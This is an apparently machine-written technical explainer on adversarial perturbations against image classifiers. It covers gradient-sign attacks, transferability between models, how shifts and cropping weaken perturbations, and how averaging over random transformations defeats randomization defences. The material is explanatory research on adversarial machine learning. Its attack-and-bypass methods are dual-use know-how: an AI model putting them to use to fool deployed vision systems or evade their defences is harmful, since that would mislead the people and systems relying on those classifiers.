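# Translation-invariant adversarial perturbations

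## Adversarial perturbations, gradients and transfer between models

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier mislabel it. People usually notice nothing, or at most faint grain. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described such perturbations for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that the same perturbation could make a second network, trained on different images, mislabel the same picture.

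A translation-invariant perturbation is one that keeps its effect when the image shifts by a few pixels. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) proposed computing one perturbation that raises a classifier's error on many slightly shifted copies of an image. To avoid processing every copy, they computed the gradient on the unshifted image and smoothed it with a kernel before each attack step.

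### Loss, gradient and the size limit

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. For ImageNet, the photo collection used in most experiments in this field, the list has 1,000 labels. The loss measures how wrong the output is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. After training has adjusted the network's weights to lower the loss, an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

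To raise the loss, the attacker needs to know whether to increase or decrease each pixel value. The input gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each value increases. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has three values per pixel, so its gradient has 268,203 numbers. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all of them in one pass. If gᵢ is the gradient at value i and δᵢ is the change to that value, the loss rises by roughly the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. This approximation is good only for small changes.

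Without a limit on the perturbation's size, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the whole picture. The L-infinity limit, ε, caps the change to each value separately and is commonly set to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses limits of 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing each of N values by 16 gives an L2 length of 16√N, or about 8,300 for the image above, and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) uses 16√N as its L2 limit. This limit allows a few pixels to change by far more than 16 if others change by less.

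### One signed step, and then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the simplest attack from the sum of products gᵢδᵢ. Under an L-infinity limit each term is independent of the others, so the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

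Here x is the image, y its true label, J the loss and ∇J the input gradient. The sign function turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. The method is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a linear model it gives exactly the worst perturbation within the limit, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary networks are linear enough for the method to work on them too. They explained that invisible changes have large effects because the small effects of changing each input add up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the step changes its output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed. An effect of a thousandth of a unit per value adds up to 268 units over 268,203 values.

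There is also a practical reason to use the sign of the gradient. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) points out that raw gradient entries can be as small as 10⁻⁹. An ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, so adding the raw gradient would leave the picture unchanged.

Taking the sign of the gradient discards the sizes of its entries. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-pixel example in which gradients of 0.5 and 0.1 become steps of equal length, and the resulting direction is 33.7 degrees away from the gradient. The angle is larger on real images. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 1,000 images and found a cosine similarity of 0.64 between the gradient and its sign, an angle of about 50 degrees. Entries drawn from a normal distribution would give about 0.80, so real gradients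 must have a few large entries and many small ones. Exact zeros are rare, as *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one. Smoothing the gradient before a one-step attack can therefore change the perturbation only at pixels where the smoothing changes a sign.

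A step of 16 brightness levels is also a long way to trust a linear approximation. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced and which later papers mostly call I-FGSM, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

The clip operation keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1, and took 20 steps when ε was 16. A common choice now is ten steps of 1.6. A pixel then changes by the full 16 only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign is positive seven times and negative three times, the pixel ends up 6.4 above its original value.

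MI-FGSM, from Dong and colleagues' 2017 paper, adds momentum, a running sum of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it puts the gradients on the same scale, since their size varies a good deal between iterations. The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. The method reduces to I-FGSM when μ is 0 and weights all past gradients equally when μ is 1, the setting that worked best on other models. Dong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between successive steps was higher with momentum, so the perturbation changes direction less. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still attributes momentum's benefit against other models to this steadier direction.

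### Surrogates, victims and overfitting

All these formulas need a gradient, which an attacker often cannot get from the model they want to fool. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights, and so can compute its gradients, and black-box otherwise. A black-box attacker can instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then try it on the victim model. The perturbation transfers if it also fools the victim.

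The success rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim misclassifies. Some papers count differently. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a "fooling rate" measured only on images that already fool the surrogate. The choice of measure can change the result a lot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested an iterative attack that pushes each image towards its least likely label, using two copies of the Inception v3 network with different random starting weights. Of the images that the first copy classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, 13% also fooled the second. The second copy's total error rate on the perturbed images was 32%, but that includes images it would have misclassified anyway. Dong and colleagues avoided this in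 2017 by using only images that all their models classified correctly before the attack.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. Their results for two undefended models (classifiers trained normally, without protection against perturbations) show how much an attack's success can differ between its surrogate and a victim. The surrogate is ResNet-50, and the victim is VGG-16, an older and simpler design. The attacks use ε = 16, and the iterative ones take ten steps.

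| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Success on VGG-16 (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% |

Iterating the attack raises its success rate on the surrogate model from about 50% to nearly 100%, but reduces its success rate on the victim model by a third.

The usual explanation for why longer iterative attacks transfer less well is overfitting. Two networks that do the same task have similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image. A long search on one network can find a perturbation that raises the loss only on that network, much as a model can memorise its training data and then do badly on new examples. Kurakin and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* but did not test it. In 2017, Dong and colleagues found that success on other models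 gradually fell as they raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten, but stayed high when they added momentum.

That curve alone is inconclusive, because the perturbations also differ in size. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full 16, whereas I-FGSM changes many by less, and the smaller size alone might make a perturbation transfer worse. Dong and colleagues mention that momentum increases the perturbation's L2 norm and that this may help.

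Another of their experiments separates the two explanations fairly well. With ResNet-152 as the victim and Inception v3 as the only surrogate, going from FGSM to I-FGSM lowered success from 25.3% to 16.2%. Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2, each used alone, showed drops too. But when the attack had to raise the loss of all three surrogates together, iterating *raised* success on ResNet-152, from 35.9% to 43.5%. I-FGSM perturbations are no longer than FGSM's in that case either, so size can't be the whole story. What changed is that a pocket peculiar to one network no longer counted for much. (The harm from iterating on a single surrogate isn't universal. Against Inception v3, perturbations from Inception v4 did slightly better with iteration, 35.8% against 32.7%.)

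Much of the later work aims to keep the benefit of iterating without the overfitting. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed the diverse inputs method (DIM) in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. Before computing each gradient, the attack, with probability one half, resizes the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels and randomly pads it with zeros up to 330. For transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, this raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 14.8% to 35.5%, and of MI-FGSM from 36.6% to 63.9%. The random padding also shifts the image within its frame, so DIM already includes some translation.

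Restoring the gradient sizes that the sign function discards helps less than adding momentum. Zhang and colleagues weighted each pixel's step by the rank of its gradient. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, this raised I-FGSM's success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 45.6%, well below the rate with momentum.

### Kernels, spatial frequency and shifts

The kernel method of 2019 changes the gradient at an earlier point, before the sign, by convolution. Convolving a row of numbers with a kernel means replacing each number by a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours; the kernel is the list of weights. Take the kernel ¼, ½, ¼ and a five-pixel row of gradient values:

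3, −1, 2, 4, −3

The new second value is ¼ · 3 + ½ · (−1) + ¼ · 2 = 0.75. The same sum at every position, with zeros assumed beyond the ends, gives

1.25, 0.75, 1.75, 1.75, −0.5

The second pixel had a weak negative gradient between two positive neighbours, and smoothing has made its gradient positive. An attack that takes the sign after smoothing will brighten that pixel, whereas plain FGSM would have darkened it. For a whole image, the kernel is a small square grid of weights, and the sum runs over horizontal and vertical offsets.

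The effect of smoothing depends on spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern alternates across the image, in cycles per pixel. The row 4, −4, 4, −4 completes a cycle every two pixels, so its frequency is 0.5. This is the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent, because each cycle needs at least one pixel for the rise and one for the fall. A checkerboard has this frequency along both axes. The kernel above reduces the row to zero except at its ends: ¼ · 4 + ½ · (−4) + ¼ · 4 = 0. A wave that repeats every four pixels keeps half its height, and one that repeats every ten keeps about 90%.

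*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) defines a function as shift-equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, and as shift-invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. Smoothing is shift-equivariant. The kernel above turns the row 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 into 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, and if the 8 moves one place to the right, the result also moves one place, to 0, 0, 2, 4, 2. Taking the largest value of the smoothed row is shift-invariant in this example, because it gives 4 in both cases.

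Convolutional networks combine equivariance and invariance. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) describes the convolutional layers as equivariant and a final pooling step, which condenses each feature map into a single number, as invariant. It also warns that signal-processing texts often use "shift-invariant" to mean equivariant.

The difference between invariance and equivariance also applies to attacks. Ignoring the edges of the frame, a perfectly shift-invariant classifier would have the same loss on a photograph of a dog wherever the dog stood. Its input gradient would be equivariant, so moving the dog two pixels to the right would move the whole pattern of gradient values with it.

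## What happens to a perturbation when the image is shifted

Real classifiers often label a perturbed photograph correctly again after it is shifted by a single pixel, whereas a perfectly shift-invariant classifier would still misclassify it however far it was shifted.

Cropping, scanning and framing move the picture and the perturbation together, so an attacker mostly has to worry about this kind of shift. An experimenter can also slide the perturbation across an image that stays still, to test how exactly the pattern has to line up with the picture beneath it. Separately, a shift can make a model give a wrong answer about an image that has no perturbation. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, changed an answer for 16–17% of images after shifts or after padding and cropping.

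### A one-pixel shift in one dimension

Suppose an image is a single row of pixels, and the classifier's loss is linear with a fixed gradient of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. The FGSM perturbation is then +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε and so on. The perturbation at each pixel adds ε to the loss, since 1 · ε and (−1) · (−ε) are both ε. If the perturbed image is shifted one pixel to the right, the brightened pixels sit where the gradient is −1, and the darkened ones sit where it is +1. Every product changes sign, so the perturbation at each pixel now reduces the loss by ε and pushes the classifier towards the true label.

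Longer runs of equal signs make the perturbation sturdier. Suppose the gradient is +1 for L pixels, then −1 for L pixels, and so on. After a shift of s pixels, with s no larger than L, the first s pixels of each block hold the perturbation meant for the block before, which has the wrong sign. The other L − s pixels still match. The gain per pixel falls from ε to

ε · [(L − s) − s] / L = ε · (1 − 2s/L)

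A one-pixel shift leaves 75% of the gain with blocks of 8 pixels, half with blocks of 4, and none with blocks of 2. A pattern with blocks of L pixels repeats every 2L pixels, so its spatial frequency is 1/(2L) cycles per pixel. This is 0.5 for the alternating row and about 0.06 for blocks of 8. At lower frequencies, the image can move further before the gain disappears.

Real gradients are less regular. If all gradient entries have the same size and a fraction p of the pixels still have the right sign after a shift, the perturbation keeps a fraction 2p − 1 of its gain. When signs vary at random from pixel to pixel, p is about one half, so almost any shift reduces the gain to about zero but does not reverse it.

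Whether the classifier then recovers the true label also depends on how far the perturbation had raised the loss beyond the level needed to change the label. Suppose the loss has to rise by 6. A perturbation that raises it by 6.1 will fail after nearly any shift, while one that raises it by 20 and is made of blocks 8 pixels wide still raises it by 15 after a one-pixel shift. This matters for interpreting the experiments, because several used the smallest perturbations that worked.

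The example assumes that the gradient stays in place when the image moves. This holds exactly for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same for every image. In a convolutional network, the gradient follows the image to some extent, so the perturbation keeps more of its gain than the formula predicts.

### Crops, scans and phone photographs

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, used much the same linear argument to explain why cropping helps. They proposed that, for a small perturbation, a network's score for a label is roughly the clean image's score plus a weighted sum of the perturbation's pixels. A crop moves and rescales both the image and the perturbation. The clean image's score hardly changes, because the network was trained on objects in many positions and at many sizes. The perturbation's term shrinks, because the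 network was not trained to treat a moved perturbation like the original. They measured the two terms separately on three ImageNet networks and found that the perturbation's term did change much more than the clean image's.

Their perturbations were the smallest they could find that pushed the true label out of the network's top five guesses. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, these perturbations cut top-5 accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping the image to the object restored it to 78.0%. But cropping also removes background clutter, which can improve accuracy on its own. So they computed new perturbations for images that showed little except the object, then moved the frame until about 12% of it was background, without changing the scale. Accuracy rose from 1.8% to 76.8%, compared with 81.9% without a perturbation. They picked the frame at random from five positions and their mirror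 images, so this was not a pure shift. The perturbations had to be about five times as large to cause an error again after a crop, and up to eight times as large if they were made with the sign of the gradient.

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) tested a pure shift in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, which examined whether a perturbed digit on a cheque would still be misread after scanning. One of the scanner faults they simulated moved the image one column to the right and filled the gap with black. They used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits from MNIST. LeNet misclassified all 10,000 digits perturbed with FGSM, but after the shift it classified 65.3% of them correctly. With perturbations proportional to the raw gradient, it classified 68.3% correctly. The same shift lowered accuracy on clean digits from 99.0%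 to 95.0%.

These perturbations were barely strong enough to cause an error, because the FGSM attack raised ε only until LeNet made a mistake. They were nearly as sensitive to changes in the network's weights as to shifts in position. After further training on a mixture of clean and distorted digits, the network classified 56.9% of the unshifted FGSM digits correctly.

Cropping one pixel from each dimension and stretching the digit back to full size worked better than shifting it, with 78.3% of the FGSM digits read correctly. Turning every pixel black or white restored 99.2%, though that works only for images that were already nearly black and white. Graese and colleagues concluded that for text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". They extended the argument to self-driving cars, whose cameras see a traffic sign many times, each time slightly differently.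 If the classifier reads each frame correctly 90% of the time, and the frames fail independently, they put the chance of it misreading half of the 30 frames in a second at about one in a million. On those assumptions the chance is actually roughly one in 30 million. But the frames may not fail independently, because an attacker who prepares a perturbation for all the likely views can make them fail together.

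In the 2016 paper that introduced the basic iterative method, Kurakin and colleagues worked with real photographs and defined the destruction rate, the share of successful perturbations that a transformation makes harmless. The rate covers only images that the classifier classifies correctly when clean and misclassifies when perturbed, and it is the proportion of these that are classified correctly after the transformation. If the classifier still makes a mistake, the perturbation counts as having survived, even if the transformation alone would have caused the mistake.

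They printed clean and perturbed images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, without carefully controlling the light or angle. Software then used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and cut out the images. For each setting, they chose 102 images at random and tested them on Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the perturbations. These are the destruction rates for the network's top guess. The last column is for the iterative attack that pushes each image towards its least likely label.

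| Size limit ε | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Least-likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Larger perturbations mostly survive better, as expected if spare gain matters, but spare gain doesn't explain the differences between the attacks. In another run, Kurakin and colleagues printed only images that Inception v3 misclassified with at least 80% confidence. At ε = 16, FGSM's destruction rate fell to 5.1%, while the basic iterative method's rose to 60.0% and the least-likely-label attack's to 87.5%. The iterative attacks had produced very confident mistakes, but their patterns were too delicate to survive being photographed.

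It is unknown how much of this came from shifting. Photographing an image also introduces blur, noise, uneven light and perspective changes, and the QR codes should have removed most of the displacement. Kurakin and colleagues also applied distortions one at a time to 1,000 images, but they did not test shifts. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the perturbations from FGSM and the basic iterative method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed as many as 80–90% of those from the iterative attacks. The result for blur is consistent with the one-dimensional example, because blur flattens the same rapid alternation that a one-pixel shift reverses.

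### One pixel of padding

The most direct early test on ImageNet is in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). They enlarged 500 images to 330 by 330 pixels, then added one row and one column of zeros to make 331 by 331. The image can sit in any of the four corners of this larger frame. They computed each perturbation to work in three of the corners at once, then tested it with the image in the fourth, at the bottom right, one pixel away from the nearest attacked position.

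In a companion test they computed the perturbation at 330 pixels and stretched the image to 331. The networks had classified all the clean images correctly, so any accuracy below 100% on the perturbed ones is the attack's doing. The results for Inception v3 were:

| Attack | Accuracy in the three attacked corners | Accuracy in the fourth corner | Accuracy before stretching | Accuracy after stretching |
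|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 36.4% | 39.6% | 30.8% | 56.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 34.5% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.9% | 97.2% | 2.6% | 99.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.8% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 97.8% |

DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation with a general-purpose optimiser. Before any shift, both fooled the network almost every time, but a one-pixel shift made nearly all of DeepFool's perturbations and most of Carlini–Wagner's ineffective. The other networks gave similar results. On a 101-layer ResNet, for example, the shift raised accuracy from 0.9% under both attacks to 95.2% for DeepFool and 76.8% for Carlini–Wagner.

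Xie and colleagues interpret this as overfitting by iterative attacks. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the attacks it compares also differ in how much they change the image. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that works and so stop close to the decision boundary, whereas FGSM always uses the full ε. An iterative attack that also used the full ε, such as I-FGSM, would have been a fairer comparison. The phone photographs are better evidence that iteration itself makes a perturbation fragile, since both kinds of attack had the same limit there.

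The padding test also does not show that FGSM perturbations are unaffected by position. The attack had already used three neighbouring positions to compute them, which may be why the fourth made so little difference. It had used only one image size, and stretching the image raised accuracy against FGSM by 15 to 25 percentage points. Stretching is also a harsher change than the total drift of one pixel over 330 suggests, because interpolation mixes two old pixels wherever a new one falls between them. Halfway between pixels perturbed by +ε and −ε, the perturbation cancels to zero.

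Xie and colleagues turned this fragility into a defence. Before classifying a 299 × 299 pixel image, the defended network resizes it to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame padded with zeros. They counted 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. On 5,000 clean images that Inception v3 had classified correctly without the defence, accuracy fell only to 97.3%. When the attacker ignored the random step, accuracy was 98.3% against DeepFool, 96.9% against Carlini–Wagner and 52.4% against FGSM at ε = 10.

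They also tried an attacker who knew about the defence and computed each perturbation for 21 fixed combinations of size and position. Accuracy fell to 81.3%, 62.9% and 32.8% respectively. An attack on all the patterns at once, they argued, was computationally impossible. The defence, added to a network whose training had included perturbed images, came second of 107 entries in a 2017 competition for defences, with a normalised score of 0.924. The network without the random step scored 0.773. (The diverse inputs method, or DIM, puts almost the same resizing and padding to work on the attacker's side.)

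### Perturbations computed for many positions

At each step, an attacker can process a small random sample of the 12,528 patterns instead of all of them, provided the sample is new each time. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) presents a general attack based on this idea, called expectation over transformation. The attacker first decides which transformations the image may undergo and how likely each one is. At every step, the attack draws a few of them at random, applies them to the current image, and computes the gradient through each transformation back to the original pixels. It then averages the gradients and takes a step. The attack therefore raises the average result over the whole range of transformations, and a pattern that works in only one position contributes little to that average.

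"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tests perturbations optimised to work across random transformations, using 1,000 ImageNet images and Inception v3. Each perturbation was meant to make the network give a particular wrong label, chosen at random for each image, which is harder than causing any mistake. The transformations were rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, brightness changes, added noise, and a shift to any position within the frame. Each perturbed image was tested under 1,000 new transformations. On average, the network gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time and the true label 0.9% of the time. Under the same transformations, it recognised the original images 70.0% of the time.

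The method also worked on objects. For each of ten 3D computer models, including a barrel, a dog and a sofa, they chose 20 target labels and computed surface colourings that produced the target label from 83.4% of viewpoints on average. They then 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100 and correctly in ten. Graese and colleagues' estimate of one in a million for a second of video does not apply to an object like the turtle, because misclassifications of its different views are correlated.

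Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations, and some of theirs were visible. Their attack used no fixed ε in these experiments and instead balanced success against a measure of visible colour difference. The 96.4% therefore doesn't measure how well a perturbation of a given size can survive a shift, and it can't be compared with the results for FGSM at ε = 10.

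Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the padding defence by applying expectation over transformation to random resizing and padding, with a fixed perturbation limit of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, compared with 32.8% under the strongest attack the defence's designers had tried. They counted the attack as successful only if the defended network misclassified the image in all ten random trials. They thought the earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 fixed patterns. They also defeated random cropping and rescaling with the same method, which refutes a suggestion by Luo and colleagues that a classifier could always escape by switching to a different crop.

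Ordinary perturbations are fragile, but this protects a classifier only from attackers who don't account for the shift. The attackers in the 2018 experiments knew the network's weights and the distribution of the random transformations, but not which ones the network would draw.

Researchers have kept proposing defences that randomly change the input. A recent one feeds a classifier several copies of each image at different resolutions, adds noise, small random displacements and colour changes, and combines predictions from several layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) lowered its accuracy on perturbed images from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Averaging over the randomness accounted for only part of the drop. An ordinary iterative attack with 500 steps left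 accuracy at 54.0%. Computing the perturbation on a version with a simpler rule for combining predictions lowered it to 32.6%, and also averaging gradients over random draws lowered it to 27.5%. More steps, more draws and a different loss produced the remaining drop to 11%.

### Shifts and newer models

Recent work on vision-language models mostly tests distortions other than shifts, or several distortions at once. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) subjects perturbed images to noise, JPEG compression, rotation and centre cropping, and reports an average success rate of 75.2% for its own attack when the user's question is unrelated to the attack. This was well above the rates for MI-FGSM and for PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes a defence that uses random noise to protect CLIP models, which match images to captions. Weak noise helped little, but stronger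 noise restored much of the accuracy on perturbed images while accuracy on clean ones fell only gradually. Neither paper tests shifts alone, but both results fit the older finding that perturbations are easier to disrupt than the images they are added to.

*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) provides the closest recent measurement of the effect of shifts, though it moved the perturbation and left the image in place. It tested all 169 positions within six pixels in each direction and recorded how often the perturbation still changed the network's prediction. Unshifted MI-FGSM perturbations with ε = 16 fooled ResNet-50 on 94.9% of images, but the average over the 169 positions was 24%. For BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing gradients, the average was 55%.

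Shifting the perturbation across a still image is probably a harsher test than shifting the two together. To the extent that a network's gradient follows the image, only a perturbation that moves with the image stays aligned with the gradient. In the fixed-gradient example, both kinds of shift would reduce the perturbation's effect by the same amount.

Liu and Wang measured five attacks in this way, and the ones that tolerated displacement better also had higher average success over nine networks. This is a correlation across only five attacks, and attacks that tolerate displacement better don't always transfer better. FGSM's perturbations survived the phone camera better than those of the iterative attacks. But *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared FGSM with a five-step version on 30 pairs of ImageNet networks, and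 the five-step version transferred better in 22 of them.

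## Why image classifiers are not shift-invariant

An exactly shift-invariant classifier gives a photograph the same label after any shift. So if shifting a whole perturbed photograph by one pixel restores the right label, the classifier must treat some pixel positions differently from others. Shift invariance would not eliminate adversarial perturbations, though, and in some cases it provably makes a classifier easier to fool.

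Convolutional layers followed by a sum over each feature map give exact invariance if every layer computes an output at every pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10. It was invariant and reached about 80% accuracy, similar to an ordinary version. Running every layer at full resolution requires too much computation for larger images.

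### Subsampling

Networks save computation by keeping fewer positions in deeper layers. A convolution with a stride of 2 computes its output at every second pixel, and a max-pooling layer typically keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* splits max-pooling into two steps and works through them on a row of eight values. The row wraps around, so the first value is the right-hand neighbour of the last.

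| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Every second result | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The maxima shift with the input, but keeping only every second one breaks this equivariance. Summing the outputs doesn't restore invariance, because a one-pixel shift changes the total from 2 to 4. A two-pixel shift would only have reordered the outputs.

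Each further layer with a stride of 2 doubles the shift needed for an exact match, so after five such layers it is 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss put the total downsampling factor for InceptionResNetV2, a large ImageNet network, at 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 gives an exact match. Accuracy shows the same periodicity. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested simple networks on shifted MNIST digits with pooling blocks 2, 3 or 4 pixels wide. Accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the block width and dropped in between.

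The input gradient also depends on the position of the subsampling grid. In max-pooling, backpropagation passes the gradient only to the largest value in each block, and the blocks stay fixed when the image shifts. In a convolution with kernel weights a, b, c and a stride of 2, the pixel under the centre of one output receives b · g₁, where g₁ is the loss's gradient at that output. The next pixel, which lies between this output and the next, receives c · g₁ + a · g₂, where g₂ is the gradient at the next output. These two formulas alternate along the row, so a one-pixel shift switches the formula that applies to each part of the image. The perturbation from a gradient-based attack therefore depends on the grid's position too.

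### Aliasing

By the sampling theorem, a layer that keeps every s-th value loses no information only if all spatial frequencies in the original pattern lie below 1/(2s) cycles per pixel, which is 0.25 for a stride of 2. Higher frequencies reappear as lower ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, keeping every second value of the row 4, −4, 4, −4 gives all 4s, a uniform brightening. If the row shifts by one pixel, the kept values are all −4, a uniform darkening. This is the sign reversal from the one-dimensional example with an alternating gradient, and subsampling can produce such a gradient. A layer that adds up every second pixel has the gradient 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant ½ plus an alternation of ±½.

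Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built a small attack on this principle. Their target computes horizontal brightness differences with a stride of 2. They perturbed the pixels that the stride keeps and used the discarded ones to make the change harder to see. The picture looks the same to a person, but the output changes completely. They designed this perturbation by hand, so it shows that an attack can exploit aliasing, but not how much gradient-based attacks rely on it.

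The textbook remedy is to blur before subsampling. If the kernel ¼, ½, ¼ smooths the maxima in the table first, the kept values are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75 four times for the shifted one. The two outputs still differ, but their totals now agree because the kernel removes the frequency of 0.5, the only one that a stride of 2 turns into a constant. Azulay and Weiss prove more generally that if the kept values are enough to interpolate the missing ones, the sum of the kept values is a fixed multiple of the sum over all positions, so a shift can't change it.

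The guarantee holds only until the next nonlinear step. In an example adapted from Azulay and Weiss, a row contains one bright pixel, and the kernel 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 blurs it. Keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on where the bright pixel was. Both add up to 8. The next layer subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first row becomes all zeros, but the 6 in the second row becomes 1, so the network detects the feature in one position and misses it in the other.

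Training could in principle produce filters that prevent aliasing. But Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found that an image classifier capable of implementing such filters still let aliasing through in its intermediate layers. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, building the blur into ResNet-50 raised the share of ImageNet images it labelled the same way at two different shifts by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, with larger gains for wider kernels. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring removes information.

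### Borders, final layers and resizing

A 3-by-3 kernel centred on an edge pixel extends past the image, and networks commonly fill the missing pixels with zeros. An object near the edge therefore produces different features from the same object in the middle, and the difference spreads further inward with each layer. The gradient also changes. Along a row, a middle pixel contributes to three outputs of a 3-wide kernel, but the last pixel contributes to only two, so its gradient has one fewer term. Moving a picture inside a frame of zeros, as in the one-pixel padding test, changes both its distance from the border and its alignment with the stride grid, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

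Some networks depend on position by design. VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position in the last feature map, so the gradient flowing back from a feature depends on the feature's position. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced these layers with a global average and a single classification layer. They tested 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels, filling the gaps with repeated copies of the image to avoid black borders. The average loss of accuracy from shifting fell from 9 points to 6, and to 5 in a version that also took averages after earlier pooling layers. The remaining loss presumably comes from subsampling, which the new layers don't change.

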